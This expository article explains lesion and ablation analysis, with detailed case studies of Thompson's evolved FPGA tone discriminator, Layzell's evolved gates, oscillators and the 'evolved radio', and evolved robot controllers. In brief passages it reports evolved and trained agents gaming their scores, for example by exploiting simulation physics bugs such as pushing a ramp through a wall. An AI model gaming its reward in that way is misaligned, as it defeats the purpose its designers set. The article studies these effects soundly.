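# Lesion and ablation analysis of evolved and trained systems

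## What can removing a part of a working system show?

Lesion analysis, or ablation analysis, is a way to find out what a working system depends on. An experimenter disables part of the system, runs it again and measures how its performance changes. The reasoning comes from neurology. Paul Broca linked an area of the left frontal cortex to speech after finding it damaged in a patient with defective speech, as *Advancements in the Quest to Map, Monitor, and Manipulate Neural Circuitry* recounts. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought the word "ablation" to computer systems in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. According to Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Newell argued that engineers can build every module of a complex system and still not know how much each one contributes.

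The problem is worse for systems that nobody designed in detail. Since the 1990s, researchers have used computers to evolve electronic circuits and robot controllers, which are the networks or programs that turn a robot's or agent's inputs into actions. Most of today's AI comes from training procedures that automatically adjust huge quantities of numbers. The people who run these procedures know what they asked for and how well the result scores, but they often have to take it apart to learn how it works.

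### Solutions found by score alone

An evolutionary search starts with a population of candidates. The computer runs each one, scores it (the score is called its fitness), copies the best scorers with small random changes, and repeats the cycle, perhaps for thousands of generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot whose fitness is only the distance it walks before it falls. The changes don't have to be random. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, described in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the candidates are computer programs, a language model writes the changes, and a fixed piece of code runs and scores each new program.

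Reinforcement learning improves a single learner while it acts. At each step the learner, or agent, receives a description of its situation, outputs an action, and receives a numerical reward. The learning procedure adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. The agent has to find the rewarding actions by trying them rather than being told which to take, as the *Introduction* to Sutton and Barto's textbook stresses. A later chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describes a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office, with a reward of +1 for every can and −3 whenever its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. Language models can learn in the same way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model whose reward on mathematics problems gave equal weight to a correct final answer, which a simple rule could check, and to placing the reasoning between the prescribed tags,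 regardless of the reasoning's content.

In both procedures, many different mechanisms can earn the same score. If two robots each walk twelve metres, one with a balanced gait and the other because its feet happen to grip the laboratory carpet, they get equal scores. Sutton and Barto recommend that a reward convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. The advice is sound, but training an agent this way doesn't show how it achieves the goal. Sometimes the score doesn't even specify the goal correctly. Many of the 32 anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected describe evolved solutions that satisfied a fitness function literally, or exploited a software bug, in ways the researchers had not intended.

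### What an experimenter can remove

"Lesion" and "ablation" are two words for one act: disabling a part, an input or an environmental feature of a finished system and measuring the change in its behaviour. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that neuroscientists prefer the first word and researchers who study the insides of neural networks the second. Geneticists say "knockout" when they disable a gene, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives that as another name for ablation in neural networks too. Clamping is one way to do it. The experimenter leaves the component in place but holds its output at a constant value, so that it carries no signal. In its simplest form the measurement is a subtraction:

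effect of removing X = performance of the intact system − performance without X

A dependency is any part, input or condition whose removal changes performance, alone or in combination with other removals. The definition includes combined removals because a backup can hide a dependency when only one thing is removed at a time.

Suppose a two-wheeled robot has learned to drive to a lamp. It has a light sensor on each side of its front and a neural network of a dozen units as its controller, and its score depends on how close it is to the lamp after one minute. An experimenter can remove a component by clamping one unit of the network, which makes the robot drive in circles. The experimenter can also remove an input by taping over the left light sensor, which makes the robot veer to the right. Finally, the experimenter can remove a feature of the surroundings. Throughout training, the lamp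 hung on a plywood partition. If the experimenter takes the partition away and hangs the lamp from a wire in the same spot, the robot drives under the lamp and on across the room, because it had never learned to stop and the partition had been blocking its way. This last experiment is easy to overlook because it leaves the robot untouched.

### Finished systems and training methods

In machine-learning papers, an "ablation study" usually means leaving one ingredient out of the design or training method, training again from the start, and comparing the two results, rather than removing a part of a working system. For example, *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary search in which language-model agents run experiments on candidate programs between evaluations. To measure what the experiments contribute, the researchers ran an otherwise identical search with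 experimentation switched off. The full version produced better programs on two design tasks, with three different language models. This is good evidence that experimentation helps the search, but it doesn't show how any of the resulting programs works.

Removing part of a system before training can give a very different result from damaging the same part after training. DETR is a neural network that finds and labels objects in photographs. Its encoder refines the image information, and its decoder uses it to place boxes around objects. DETR's inventors removed the whole encoder before training and lost 3.9 percentage points of average precision, a standard detection score. Hütten and colleagues took a trained DETR and randomly set weights to zero in its attention layers, which combine information from different places, averaging the results over 100 random draws. With half of the encoder's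 attention weights removed, a measure of how well the boxes fit the objects fell by 39 points, from about 70 to about 31.

Those figures are in different units, so their ratio means little. Comparing the order of importance is safer, and that order changed too. Hütten and colleagues had predicted from the retraining results that damage to the decoder's attention would hurt most and damage to the encoder's least. In fact the encoder was the most sensitive part, and one of the decoder's two kinds of attention layer hardly mattered. This is probably because a network trained without an encoder learns to manage without one, while a network trained with an encoder comes to rely on it. Retraining therefore shows whether a part is worth including, but only the experiment on the finished network examines the network that exists. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial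 Neural Networks*, had already removed parts of two trained image classifiers in this way, and found that particular parts represent particular features of the data, some of them in duplicate.

### Necessity and sufficiency

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, gives the usual definitions. A component S is necessary for a behaviour B if removing S makes B disappear. S is sufficient for B if B occurs when only S is active.

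Ablation shows only whether a part is necessary under the conditions tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that removing a feature may eliminate a behaviour on one set of inputs but not on another, where a different feature compensates. Negative results have the same limit. Several studies had argued that the dentate gyrus, a region of the hippocampus, is not necessary for retrieving memories. Yet activating it can trigger retrieval, and *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* observes that researchers who planned their experiments around the earlier literature might never have discovered this. The removal studies had shown that the brain can do without the region in certain tasks, but that does not rule out a role in memory.

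Sufficiency is harder to test. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a neural network that models proteins, applies the definition literally. Its experimenters set every component except the supposed mechanism to zero and checked whether the network still produced the behaviour. Activation patching is a less disruptive test. The experimenter runs the network on an input that contains the relevant information, copies the activity of S into a run on an input that lacks it, and watches for the behaviour. Because the rest of the network is still running, success shows that S can switch the behaviour on with everything else in place, which does not meet the condition that "only S is active". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to researchers who go straight from a patching result to the claim that S is *the* mechanism for B, because other routes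 through the network may work equally well and the behaviour might survive the loss of S. The paper endorses restoring the activity of S in one experiment and corrupting it in another.

Some neuroscientists would rather drop the words "necessary" and "sufficient" altogether. In *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*, Grace Lindsay considers the claim that a certain brainstem structure is sufficient for a mouse's cries. A mouse also needs lungs, vocal cords and many other conditions that nobody has listed, and an experimenter with a slightly different set-up may reach the opposite conclusion in good faith. Anderson and Sternberg (2019) had answered an earlier complaint of this kind in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, saying that geneticists use the phrase as shorthand for the results of different kinds of experiment, not in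 its formal logical sense. The shorthand seems harmless as long as it is read with its conditions, and Lindsay similarly concludes that sufficiency is always conditional. For the imaginary robot, "this unit is sufficient for a left turn" is short for a claim that includes working motors, a floor with some grip and a charged battery.

### Why a necessary part may not do the computing

Removing the robot's battery stops it from moving at all, a more drastic effect than clamping any one unit produced. By the definition above, the battery is necessary for reaching the lamp, but it does not work out where the lamp is. Inferring that X computes the behaviour because performance falls without X is just as weak when X is a cluster of units deep inside a network, although it looks more plausible there.

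Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, set out what else an experimenter can do. They define a mechanism as a collection of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon, and they combine three experiments to show that a part belongs to it:

1. Inhibit the part, set the behaviour going, and see whether the outcome changes.
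2. Stimulate the part directly and see whether the outcome follows.
3. Set the behaviour going normally and see whether the part's activity changes along the way.

The experiments must also involve the same kind of activity, in overlapping ranges. Brushing a roundworm's head makes a touch neuron fire faster. Extreme stimulation can kill that neuron, but no amount of brushing will, so we can't learn anything about how the worm responds to touch from the effects of lethal stimulation.

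A steering unit in the robot's network would pass all three tests. Its output would rise when the lamp moved to the left, and forcing the output higher within its normal range would turn the robot left. The battery passes only the first test, because its voltage does not follow the lamp's position and adjusting the voltage cannot steer the robot.

Craver and colleagues accept that a part that fails a test may still be relevant. A bicycle's bottom bracket, the fixed housing in which the pedal spindle turns, also fails the second and third tests, but it is part of the drive train and contributes by staying still. Even the first test can miss a working part. When a surgeon removes one of a person's two kidneys, the other compensates. Because of such redundancy, experimenters also remove parts in combination and divide the credit among them with measures such as the Shapley value.

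The psychologist Richard Gregory raised a different concern in an interview for Web of Stories. Removing a component from a radio may make the radio howl, but that doesn't mean the component was a howl suppressor. The removal creates a different machine, in which every surviving part works in altered surroundings. Similarly, when the robot with the clamped unit drives in circles, the circling is the behavior of a damaged robot, and calling the unit an "anti-circling unit" would explain nothing about the intact one.

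Even a complete and correct list of a system's necessary parts can fail to explain how the system works. In a parable from *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out the few that have trouble only with their displays, and finds that the damage overlaps on the video card. Similar work on disks and ports yields an accurate map of which regions are necessary for which functions, but the neuropsychologist still could not say how a computer works.

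### When is a dependency acceptable?

Suppose the experimenter has established that the robot needs the plywood partition. More removals will not show whether this is a fault, because they test only what the robot's success depends on. Calling it a fault is a normative judgment that the dependency is unacceptable, given what the robot is for.

A legitimate mechanism is a cause of success that the task allows and that holds across the conditions of intended use. An artifact is a cause of success that comes from the particular test, training data or apparatus and does not serve the task's purpose. The term "artifact" comes from laboratory science, where it means a misleading result produced by the equipment or technique. Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen found no standard definition in the philosophy of science and wrote one, which WashU's *One researcher's artifact is another's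 result* summarises. Their definition has two components. The causal component is a deviant process that disturbs the normal link between the object and the data, and the pragmatic component depends on what the researcher wants to learn. For example, kidney stones produce sparkles on an ultrasound screen, which an anatomist would call artifacts because nothing in the kidney sparkles, but which a doctor looking for stones would treat as the finding.

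Their definition concerns data, but it applies fairly easily to evolved and trained systems. If the robot will work in a warehouse where every lamp marks a loading bay with a solid back wall, driving until something stops it is a simple and reliable way to park, and the dependency on a wall is legitimate. If the lamps hang over open doorways, the same behaviour is an artifact of the room in which the robot trained. The plywood experiment gives the same result in both cases, so judging the dependency requires knowing where the robot will work, although tests under varied conditions can supply much of the evidence. The size of the effect doesn't settle the question either, since the robot also loses its entire score without its battery, which is a legitimate dependency.

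## What did evolved electronic circuits turn out to depend on?

Evolved systems can depend on things that are hard to guess. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described a circuit that an evolutionary search had arranged directly on a chip, without simulation. He then analyzed the circuit cell by cell and found that some of the cells it needed had no path to its output.

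### The tone discriminator

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of a Xilinx XC6216, which has 64 × 64 cells. Each cell exchanges signals with its four neighbours and contains a function unit, which computes a simple logic function of two or three inputs. On each side, the cell sends out either the function unit's result or a signal passed unchanged from another side. The search varied the 1,800 bits that specify the functions and connections of the 100 cells.

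The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and at 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the input against a clock or the charging of a capacitor through a resistor, but Thompson supplied neither. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while the two waves have periods of 1 millisecond and 0.1 milliseconds. Many people thought the cells were too fast to time such long periods.

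The search kept a population of 50 bit strings. In each generation the best string survived unchanged, and the other 49 came from parents that the program picked with a bias towards high scorers, with 2.7 random bit changes each on average. To score a string, the computer loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second bursts of tone, five at each frequency, in random order. An integrator added up the output voltage over each burst, and the score was:

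fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |

A circuit therefore scored well if its average output differed between the tones, in either direction. When the constants k₁ and k₂ were both 1, small frequency-dependent effects in the measuring equipment's integration gave a positive score to circuits that merely copied their input to their output, and the search could not improve on them. Thompson adjusted the constants until copying scored zero, which left them less than 1% apart.

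Each evaluation took five seconds, so testing 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations would take a little over two weeks, which fits the two to three weeks that Thompson reports. The best of the random starting circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit was mostly copying its input. By generation 1,400, its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. Thompson thought that by generation 2,550 its waveforms would have looked absurd to a digital designer. The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one.

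The waveforms looked absurd because the circuit was not doing digital logic. A logic gate is an amplifier with very high gain, made from a few transistors. Its output normally swings immediately to one extreme or the other, and designers follow strict rules so that they can treat those extremes as 1 and 0. The fitness function did not enforce these rules, so the search could connect the amplifiers in loops, without a clock, and keep whatever voltages raised the score.

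### Finding the cells that matter

Thompson first traced every route through the wiring by which a signal could reach the output, then deleted the cells and wires that were not on any of these routes. About half of the circuit remained. Thompson assumed that any input to a function unit might matter, even one that the unit's logic function ignores, because nobody knew how these units behave in loops without a clock.

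A surviving route shows only that a cell *could* affect the output. To find the cells that did, Thompson wrote a program that looked for the largest set of cells it could clamp all at once without harming the behaviour:

1. Pick a cell at random and fix its function unit's output at 0 or 1, also at random.
2. Measure the fitness, using longer tests than the evolutionary search had used.
3. If the fitness has fallen, release the cell. Otherwise leave it clamped.
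4. Repeat, with all the earlier clamps still in place.

The last step reveals dependencies that a backup cell would otherwise mask. If either of two cells can replace the other, the program can clamp only one of them.

Leaving the clamps in place also caused a problem. Clamping certain cells in the extreme top-left corner reduced the fitness too little for even the longer tests to detect, so the program left them clamped, and together these clamps did quite noticeable damage. For example, if noise hides any loss below 0.1%, and ten cells contribute 0.05% each, the program can clamp all ten and lose 0.5% without detecting a harmful step. Thompson dealt with these cells by hand, drawing on several runs of the program and watching the output on an oscilloscope, which plots voltage against time, for several minutes to see whether a new clamp caused an occasional spike. The final list of working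 cells therefore depends partly on his manual observations.

Thirty-two cells remained. Thompson suspected that the number was small because evolutionary searches can drift towards circuits that most mutations leave unharmed, and a circuit with few working cells has fewer places where a mutation can do damage.

### Cells with no path to the output

The tracing had deleted several of the 32 cells because no chain of wires and function units led from them to the output, yet clamping them made the circuit worse. Thompson shaded these cells grey in the diagram, and they have been called the grey cells since.

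Clamping one of the grey cells in the top-left corner had little effect, adding unwanted pulses to the output or slightly delaying its response to a change of tone. Clamping the one at the bottom right severely degraded the circuit. None of that cell's neighbours used the output of its function unit, but two signals that the circuit did use passed through the cell. Thompson concluded that the grey cells must influence their immediate neighbours by some means other than the normal wiring, and suggested the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

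Lehman and colleagues retell this episode loosely, saying that Thompson disabled everything outside the main circuit because he assumed disconnected elements could have no effect. Thompson's own account is less dramatic and more useful to anyone who wants to copy the method. His program tested cells whether or not the wiring diagram gave them a role, which revealed the grey ones. An experimenter who tested only the cells with a path to the output would have missed them and drawn a circuit that did not work properly.

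### Temperature and place

Thompson next changed the circuit's surroundings. During evolution, the chip's case had been at 31.2 ± 5 °C. At that temperature, the final circuit's output was a steady 5 volts for frequencies above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for those below 1.6 kHz. In between, the output pulsed between the two levels, spending more time at 0 volts as the frequency fell. The two test tones were therefore well outside this intermediate range, although the search had never rewarded such a margin.

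A 60-watt light bulb placed near the chip raised the temperature to 43.0 °C, and opening all the laboratory windows on a cool evening lowered it to 23.5 °C. Heat shifted the whole response towards higher frequencies, and cold shifted it towards lower ones. When the circuit was hot, its output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. When it was cold, its output for the 1 kHz tone jumped to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time. One would expect this of a circuit whose only time reference is the behaviour of its components, since resistance, capacitance and signal delay all depend on temperature. The circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree range in which it had evolved and somewhat imperfectly a few degrees beyond, so Lehman and colleagues slightly overstate its sensitivity when they describe it as working only in the specific temperature conditions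 of the laboratory.

Thompson tested whether the circuit also relied on its particular patch of silicon by loading the entire final population onto a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations evolution had restored perfect performance. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original region, the best circuit again got worse and a different member worked perfectly.

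The final circuit depended on local physical details, but the population contained variants that suited other details, and adapting took 2% as many generations as the original evolution. This encouraged Thompson to propose evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, from different batches and at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring each candidate on all of them. A circuit could not score well by relying on the quirks of one chip.

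Work of this kind nearly stopped when Xilinx discontinued the chip, because other manufacturers kept secret the meaning of the bits that configure their products. Engineers later decoded the format of a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40. Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan then used one to repeat Thompson's experiment and evolved a new tone discriminator (*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA*, 2022).

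Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, had already checked whether circuits on the iCE40 also depend on the individual chip. They began with a circuit they had designed by hand, which passes a signal around a ring of cells. On four chips of the same model, it ran at frequencies between 9.365 and 9.912 MHz, a spread of almost 6%. Differences between chips can therefore change the behaviour of unclocked circuits, whether or not they were evolved.

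They then loaded an oscillator that had evolved on one chip onto three others. On two of them it gave no measurable output, and on the third it ran at a different frequency, around 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output disappeared, and it recovered when the chip cooled. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the output took several minutes to appear, as the chip warmed up. These failures are far worse than Thompson's 7%. But this oscillator performed poorly even on its original chip, where its frequency wandered by as much as 100 Hz from the target, so the comparison shows that the problem persists on modern hardware but shows little about its size.

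### A circuit at rest

In 1999 Thompson returned to the tone discriminator with Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex. By then they knew that the circuit also performed worse on a second, nominally identical chip, but they could only speculate about how it worked. They did not expect to find a neat division of labour. Engineers build large systems out of semi-independent blocks with separate jobs, and to explain such a system is usually to say what each block does. An evolved circuit may have no such blocks. Thompson and Layzell therefore asked narrower questions, mainly about whether an engineer could rely on the circuit, and put together a collection of tactics for answering them:

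- Create abnormal conditions, for example by changing the input, the temperature or the supply voltage, swapping parts for alternatives or dead ones, or injecting signals at internal points. Probing internal voltages belongs here too, because the probe itself puts a load on the circuit and can change its behaviour or stop it altogether.
- Use mathematics, including ordinary circuit theory, on whichever parts will yield to it.
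- Simulate the circuit. If the simulation fails, the circuit probably relies on some physical detail that the simulation leaves out.
- Build the same circuit from separate components, where every signal is within reach.
- Record the power consumption from moment to moment. In this type of chip it rises with the rate at which the internal voltages change.
- Use a tuned radio receiver to pick up emissions from rapidly changing signals.
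- Go back through the evolutionary record to the ancestor in which the behaviour first appeared. The mechanism may be plainer there than after thousands of generations of refinement.
- Compare slightly different high-scoring circuits from the same population.

Swapping in dead parts is the kind of lesion analysis Thompson had already done. They learned most of what they found in 1999 from the other tactics.

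They first drew the chip as logic gates, as if it were an ordinary digital circuit, and labelled the drawing's three parts A, B and C. Parts A and B contain loops, in which a gate's output eventually returns to its own input. Many of the gates are ANDs and ORs, where one input alone can fix the output. For example, an AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 whatever the other input is. Whenever the circuit's input is high, a cascade of such gates breaks every loop in A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in those parts settle at fixed values and stay there until the input goes low again. Part C, which supplies the output, is a loop that can hold its value constant by feeding it back to itself with a delay of about 9 nanoseconds.

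Thompson and Layzell found that the output changes only when the input falls from high to low. A single high pulse is enough to produce the right answer, although the search never required this. After a short pulse (50 microseconds, half a period of the 10 kHz tone) the output goes high, and after a long one (500 microseconds, half a period of the 1 kHz tone) it goes low. The answer is ready within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. The gaps between pulses can be any length, as long as the input stays low for about 200 nanoseconds.

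The logic is static from 20 nanoseconds into the pulse until the pulse ends, yet the output just afterwards depends on how long the pulse lasted. Some physical quantity must therefore be changing while no gate is switching.

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and tried to prove it wrong. They recorded the circuit's power consumption, which dropped to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to an external pin, one at a time. Sometimes this altered or destroyed the circuit's behaviour, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was still discriminating correctly, and saw no activity during the pulse. Glitches too brief to reach the pin could still have been circulating in the loops, so they designed a glitch detector using two spare cells on the chip, and it detected none in any of the loops.

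Attempts to reproduce the circuit failed. A digital simulation never discriminated between the tones, whatever values were used for the delays and the parasitic capacitances (the small, unintended capacity of wires and transistors to store charge). It did confirm that the circuit should come to rest within a few tens of nanoseconds. A copy built from separate chips also failed, although it imitated how the FPGA constructs its gates and the relative delays between them. Both copies had the right logic diagram, so whatever carries the length of the pulse is not in the diagram.

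The best clue came from the evolutionary record, in which Thompson and Layzell found the first circuit in the run that responded to frequency at all. Its output stayed low during a pulse and oscillated afterwards, at one of two frequencies depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor had always oscillated at the lower frequency. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams. Mutation had changed only details such as the source of an input that a function unit did not use. These changes make no difference to the digital logic, but they turned a useless circuit into one that the search could improve.

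Similar oscillations occur inside part A of the final circuit. When the input falls, A leaves its resting state and begins to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on the length of the pulse. Parts B and C convert the difference over the first 100 nanoseconds into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell understood this conversion well enough to simulate it, given the right starting state for A.

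This also explained the grey cells. The conversion depends critically on the delays along the connections from A to B and C, and every grey cell either lies next to one of those connections or has one running through it. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells on the chip. No part of the circuit used the grey cells' own signals. Clamping a grey cell slightly altered the electrical surroundings of a nearby wire, which slightly changed the timing of the signal on that wire.

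Thompson and Layzell did not find out what sets the starting state of A. They ruled out circulating glitches, the mixing of two fast oscillations to produce a slow one, the heating of the chip by its own activity, and metastability, in which a gate hovers for a while between 0 and 1. They guessed that some unidentified parasitic capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. In 2002 Jon Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, still described the timing mechanism as "possibly parasitic capacitance", so even a circuit of 32 cells had not been fully explained.

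### What the partial explanation could settle

Thompson and Layzell did answer one question that matters to an engineer, which is whether the circuit would keep working over the long term. The search had judged it on five seconds of behaviour at a time, but a practical device might have to run for years. Some dynamical systems behave normally for a long time and then change abruptly with no outside cause. A short test cannot detect this, and a test long enough to do so would make the search impossibly slow.

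The 1999 analysis shows that such a change is very unlikely. Each time the input goes high, the loops break and the logic returns to the same resting state. This happens at least a thousand times per second, so a slow disturbance cannot build up in the loops over many cycles. This conclusion does not depend on knowing how the circuit times a pulse.

The conclusion, however, covers only the circuit's own dynamics. It doesn't rule out failures caused by ageing components or hot weather, and Thompson had already measured the effect of temperature. The argument also has a small gap, because the unidentified quantity that records the pulse's length evidently survives the logical reset. The reset therefore doesn't exclude the possibility that charge left over from one pulse to the next will cause trouble years later, though this seems unlikely.

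### An oscilloscope as a component

Much of the difficulty came from the FPGA, whose internal parts test equipment cannot reach. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) had described an alternative, a board that lets an experimenter probe any point of the circuit. Its triangular grid of about 1,500 electronic switches can connect the pins of plug-in components in any combination. Each switch has a resistance of at least 50 ohms and a little capacitance, so an evolving circuit can use the switches themselves as components.

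Layzell first used the board to evolve a NOT gate, which turns a high input into a low output and a low input into a high output. In one run, Layzell seeded the population with a poor hand-made gate that used a single transistor. Over 470 generations, the gate's score tripled. The transistor's place in the circuit hardly changed, but all the spare switches now connected it to the 0-volt line in parallel, which lowered the resistance of that path.

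A second run started from random circuits, with two transistors available, and produced a nearly perfect gate after about 2,500 generations. In theory the gate should not have worked, because it did not use the 0-volt line and the current had nowhere to go. Layzell found that the current was flowing through the oscilloscope on the output, whose input connects to 0 volts through 10 megohms. The gate stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope.

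Unplugging one of the gate's two transistors had no apparent effect on its score. Replacing the transistor board with others gave almost identical scores, so the gate did not rely on the quirks of particular transistors. Bird and Layzell also report that the circuit worked in a simulation that represented the oscilloscope by a plain resistance. Removing the real oscilloscope had destroyed the behaviour, so all the gate needed from the instrument was its resistance. The evidence for the other dependencies on the laboratory is less complete.

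A third NOT gate, evolved with ten transistors on the board, used eight of them and failed if any one of the eight was unplugged. Layzell then removed a transistor and re-scored all 50 circuits in the population. Whichever transistor was missing, at least one circuit still scored more than 75% of the maximum, because the winning circuit's close relatives depended on different transistors. The same was true for almost every pair of transistors.

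### Oscillators that needed a particular start

The next target, an oscillator, was harder. An oscillator produces a regular wave from a steady power supply, and engineers again usually set its frequency with a resistor and a capacitor. Large capacitors are difficult to fit on a chip, so Layzell tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors and no capacitors. Bird and Layzell report that 10 of the 20 runs succeeded, producing a wave within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts.

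It is unclear how these ten circuits worked. Bird and Layzell probed a typical one with an oscilloscope and ruled out that it mixed two faster oscillations to obtain a slow one. When they replaced its transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%, so this circuit, unlike the NOT gate, depended on individual transistors. A simulation that included all the parasitic capacitance they expected in the real circuit did not oscillate. They suspected the switches, but they could access only the switches' input and output connections, not the circuitry inside.

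Some of the oscillators ran well until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, and then they stopped. This happened despite good laboratory power supplies and extensive filtering of the mains.

When the experimenters loaded the same circuit onto the board again, it oscillated whether the soldering iron was on or off, so it did not need the iron. Apparently, disconnecting the iron had stopped the oscillation by sending a tiny disturbance through the power supply, which knocked the circuit out of a state it could not return to by itself. Further tests supported this explanation. If the computer set the board's switches in a different order while loading the circuit, it failed to oscillate, although the finished wiring was the same. The circuit seems to have needed some initial condition, perhaps a charge left in the right place, that arose only if the switches closed in a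 particular sequence.

Restarting the oscillator without the soldering iron was an easy check, and it exposed the mistake. Without that check, the iron would have been recorded as an essential part of the oscillator. Removing something from a running system also disturbs the system, so a failure afterward could come from the absence or from the disturbance. Restarting the system without the thing separates the two.

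Circuits can also adapt to faults in the equipment. Jason Lohn, who led the evolvable systems group at NASA's Ames Research Center, recalled in Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) that experimenters sometimes evolved circuits with a faulty power wire by mistake, and that repairing the wire often ruined the most promising circuits.

### The evolved radio

The other circuits in the oscillator experiments included some that got high scores without oscillating properly. On the oscilloscope, their output was a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. To see how such a signal could score well, it helps to look at the fitness function:

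fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 Hz

fitness = a, otherwise

Here a is the average amplitude of the output, f is its average frequency, f_target is 25 kHz, k is a constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings. The ratio f_min/f_max is close to 1 if the frequency is steady. Layzell added the reward for amplitude because transistors almost never start to oscillate by chance, and in preliminary experiments that rewarded only oscillation, the search had no partial success to improve on. With this term, any circuit that produced a signal got some reward, even if the signal was noise.

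The search could raise this score by building an amplifier if the laboratory supplied a suitable signal. Bird and Layzell concluded that some circuits had picked up radio waves from nearby PCs. The 20 readings were 100 microseconds apart, so the test of steadiness lasted only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to pass. The frequency meter responded to anything above 10 millivolts, and the circuits' output was just strong enough to register.

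Layzell had set the 60 Hz limit so that the equipment would not mistake the 50 Hz hum of British electrical wiring for oscillation. The experimenters had thought about interference from the laboratory and had blocked the form they knew about.

A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. According to Bird and Layzell, the circuit board's copper tracks served as the aerial and led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 megohms. There is good evidence for such a sensitive input. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when a person brought a hand close to the board, stayed high while the person remained there, and fell if the person was earthed.

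The evidence for the PCs is weaker. Bird and Layzell report no test in which they switched off the computers or shielded the board and the signal disappeared. (One PC had to stay on to run the search and load the circuits, but the others did not.) They write only that it "seems" that some circuits had amplified radio signals. Their explanation is very plausible, because the circuits contained no oscillator, something was supplying a signal, and the boards demonstrably reacted to electric fields in the room. But they inferred it from the circuit's construction and output, whereas unplugging the oscilloscope was a direct test.

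Later accounts have tended to omit this caution. Salon describes a single circuit that passed the hum of a nearby computer straight to the oscilloscope, and calls this cheating. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected solutions found by AI systems, also describes one circuit, with a nearly perfect score, and calls this cheating too. Bird and Layzell wrote of "some" circuits and were rather pleased with them. They thought the search had constructed a new sense organ, much as natural evolution turned reptile jaw bones into parts of the mammalian ear. Whether the radio was an artifact therefore depends on the purpose of the experiment.

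Bird and Layzell also argued that no simulation could have produced the radio, because the programmer of a simulation must decide in advance which features of the world can affect the circuit, and nobody would have included the radio emissions of the office computers. They knew of only one earlier device that had grown its own sensors. In 1958 the cybernetician Gordon Pask trained iron threads, growing between electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. He did this by increasing the current whenever the dish gave the desired response.

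A simulated circuit cannot pick up a signal that the simulation does not contain, but whoever writes a simulation may not know everything in it. Dharna and colleagues also describe software agents that learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world and repeatedly found errors in its physics. In one case, the hiding agents kept the seekers from using a ramp by pushing it through a wall at just the right angle, which removed it from the game.

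## How are evolved robot controllers and programs taken apart?

Most evolved robot controllers are small neural networks that run on an ordinary computer, so they are easier to study than the circuits on Thompson's chip. An experimenter can record every signal without disturbing it, switch off any unit and run the trial again. Evolved computer programs have the same advantages. But even for a network with fifteen units, a complete recording is not enough to show what the units do.

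### Two ways to find the middle of a room

Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1992), in *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers*, compared two controllers that had evolved separately for the same task. The robot was a simulation of a real wheeled machine at Sussex. It had six touch sensors and two light sensors, each of which supplied a single brightness value. It usually started near the edge of an empty circular room with a black wall and a white floor and ceiling, and it had to reach the centre and stay there:

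fitness = sum over time of exp(−s × r²)

Here r is the robot's distance from the centre, and the constant s ensures that a robot near the wall scores nothing. Each candidate ran eight times from random positions, and only its worst run counted. The search varied the network's wiring and the direction and width of each light sensor's view.

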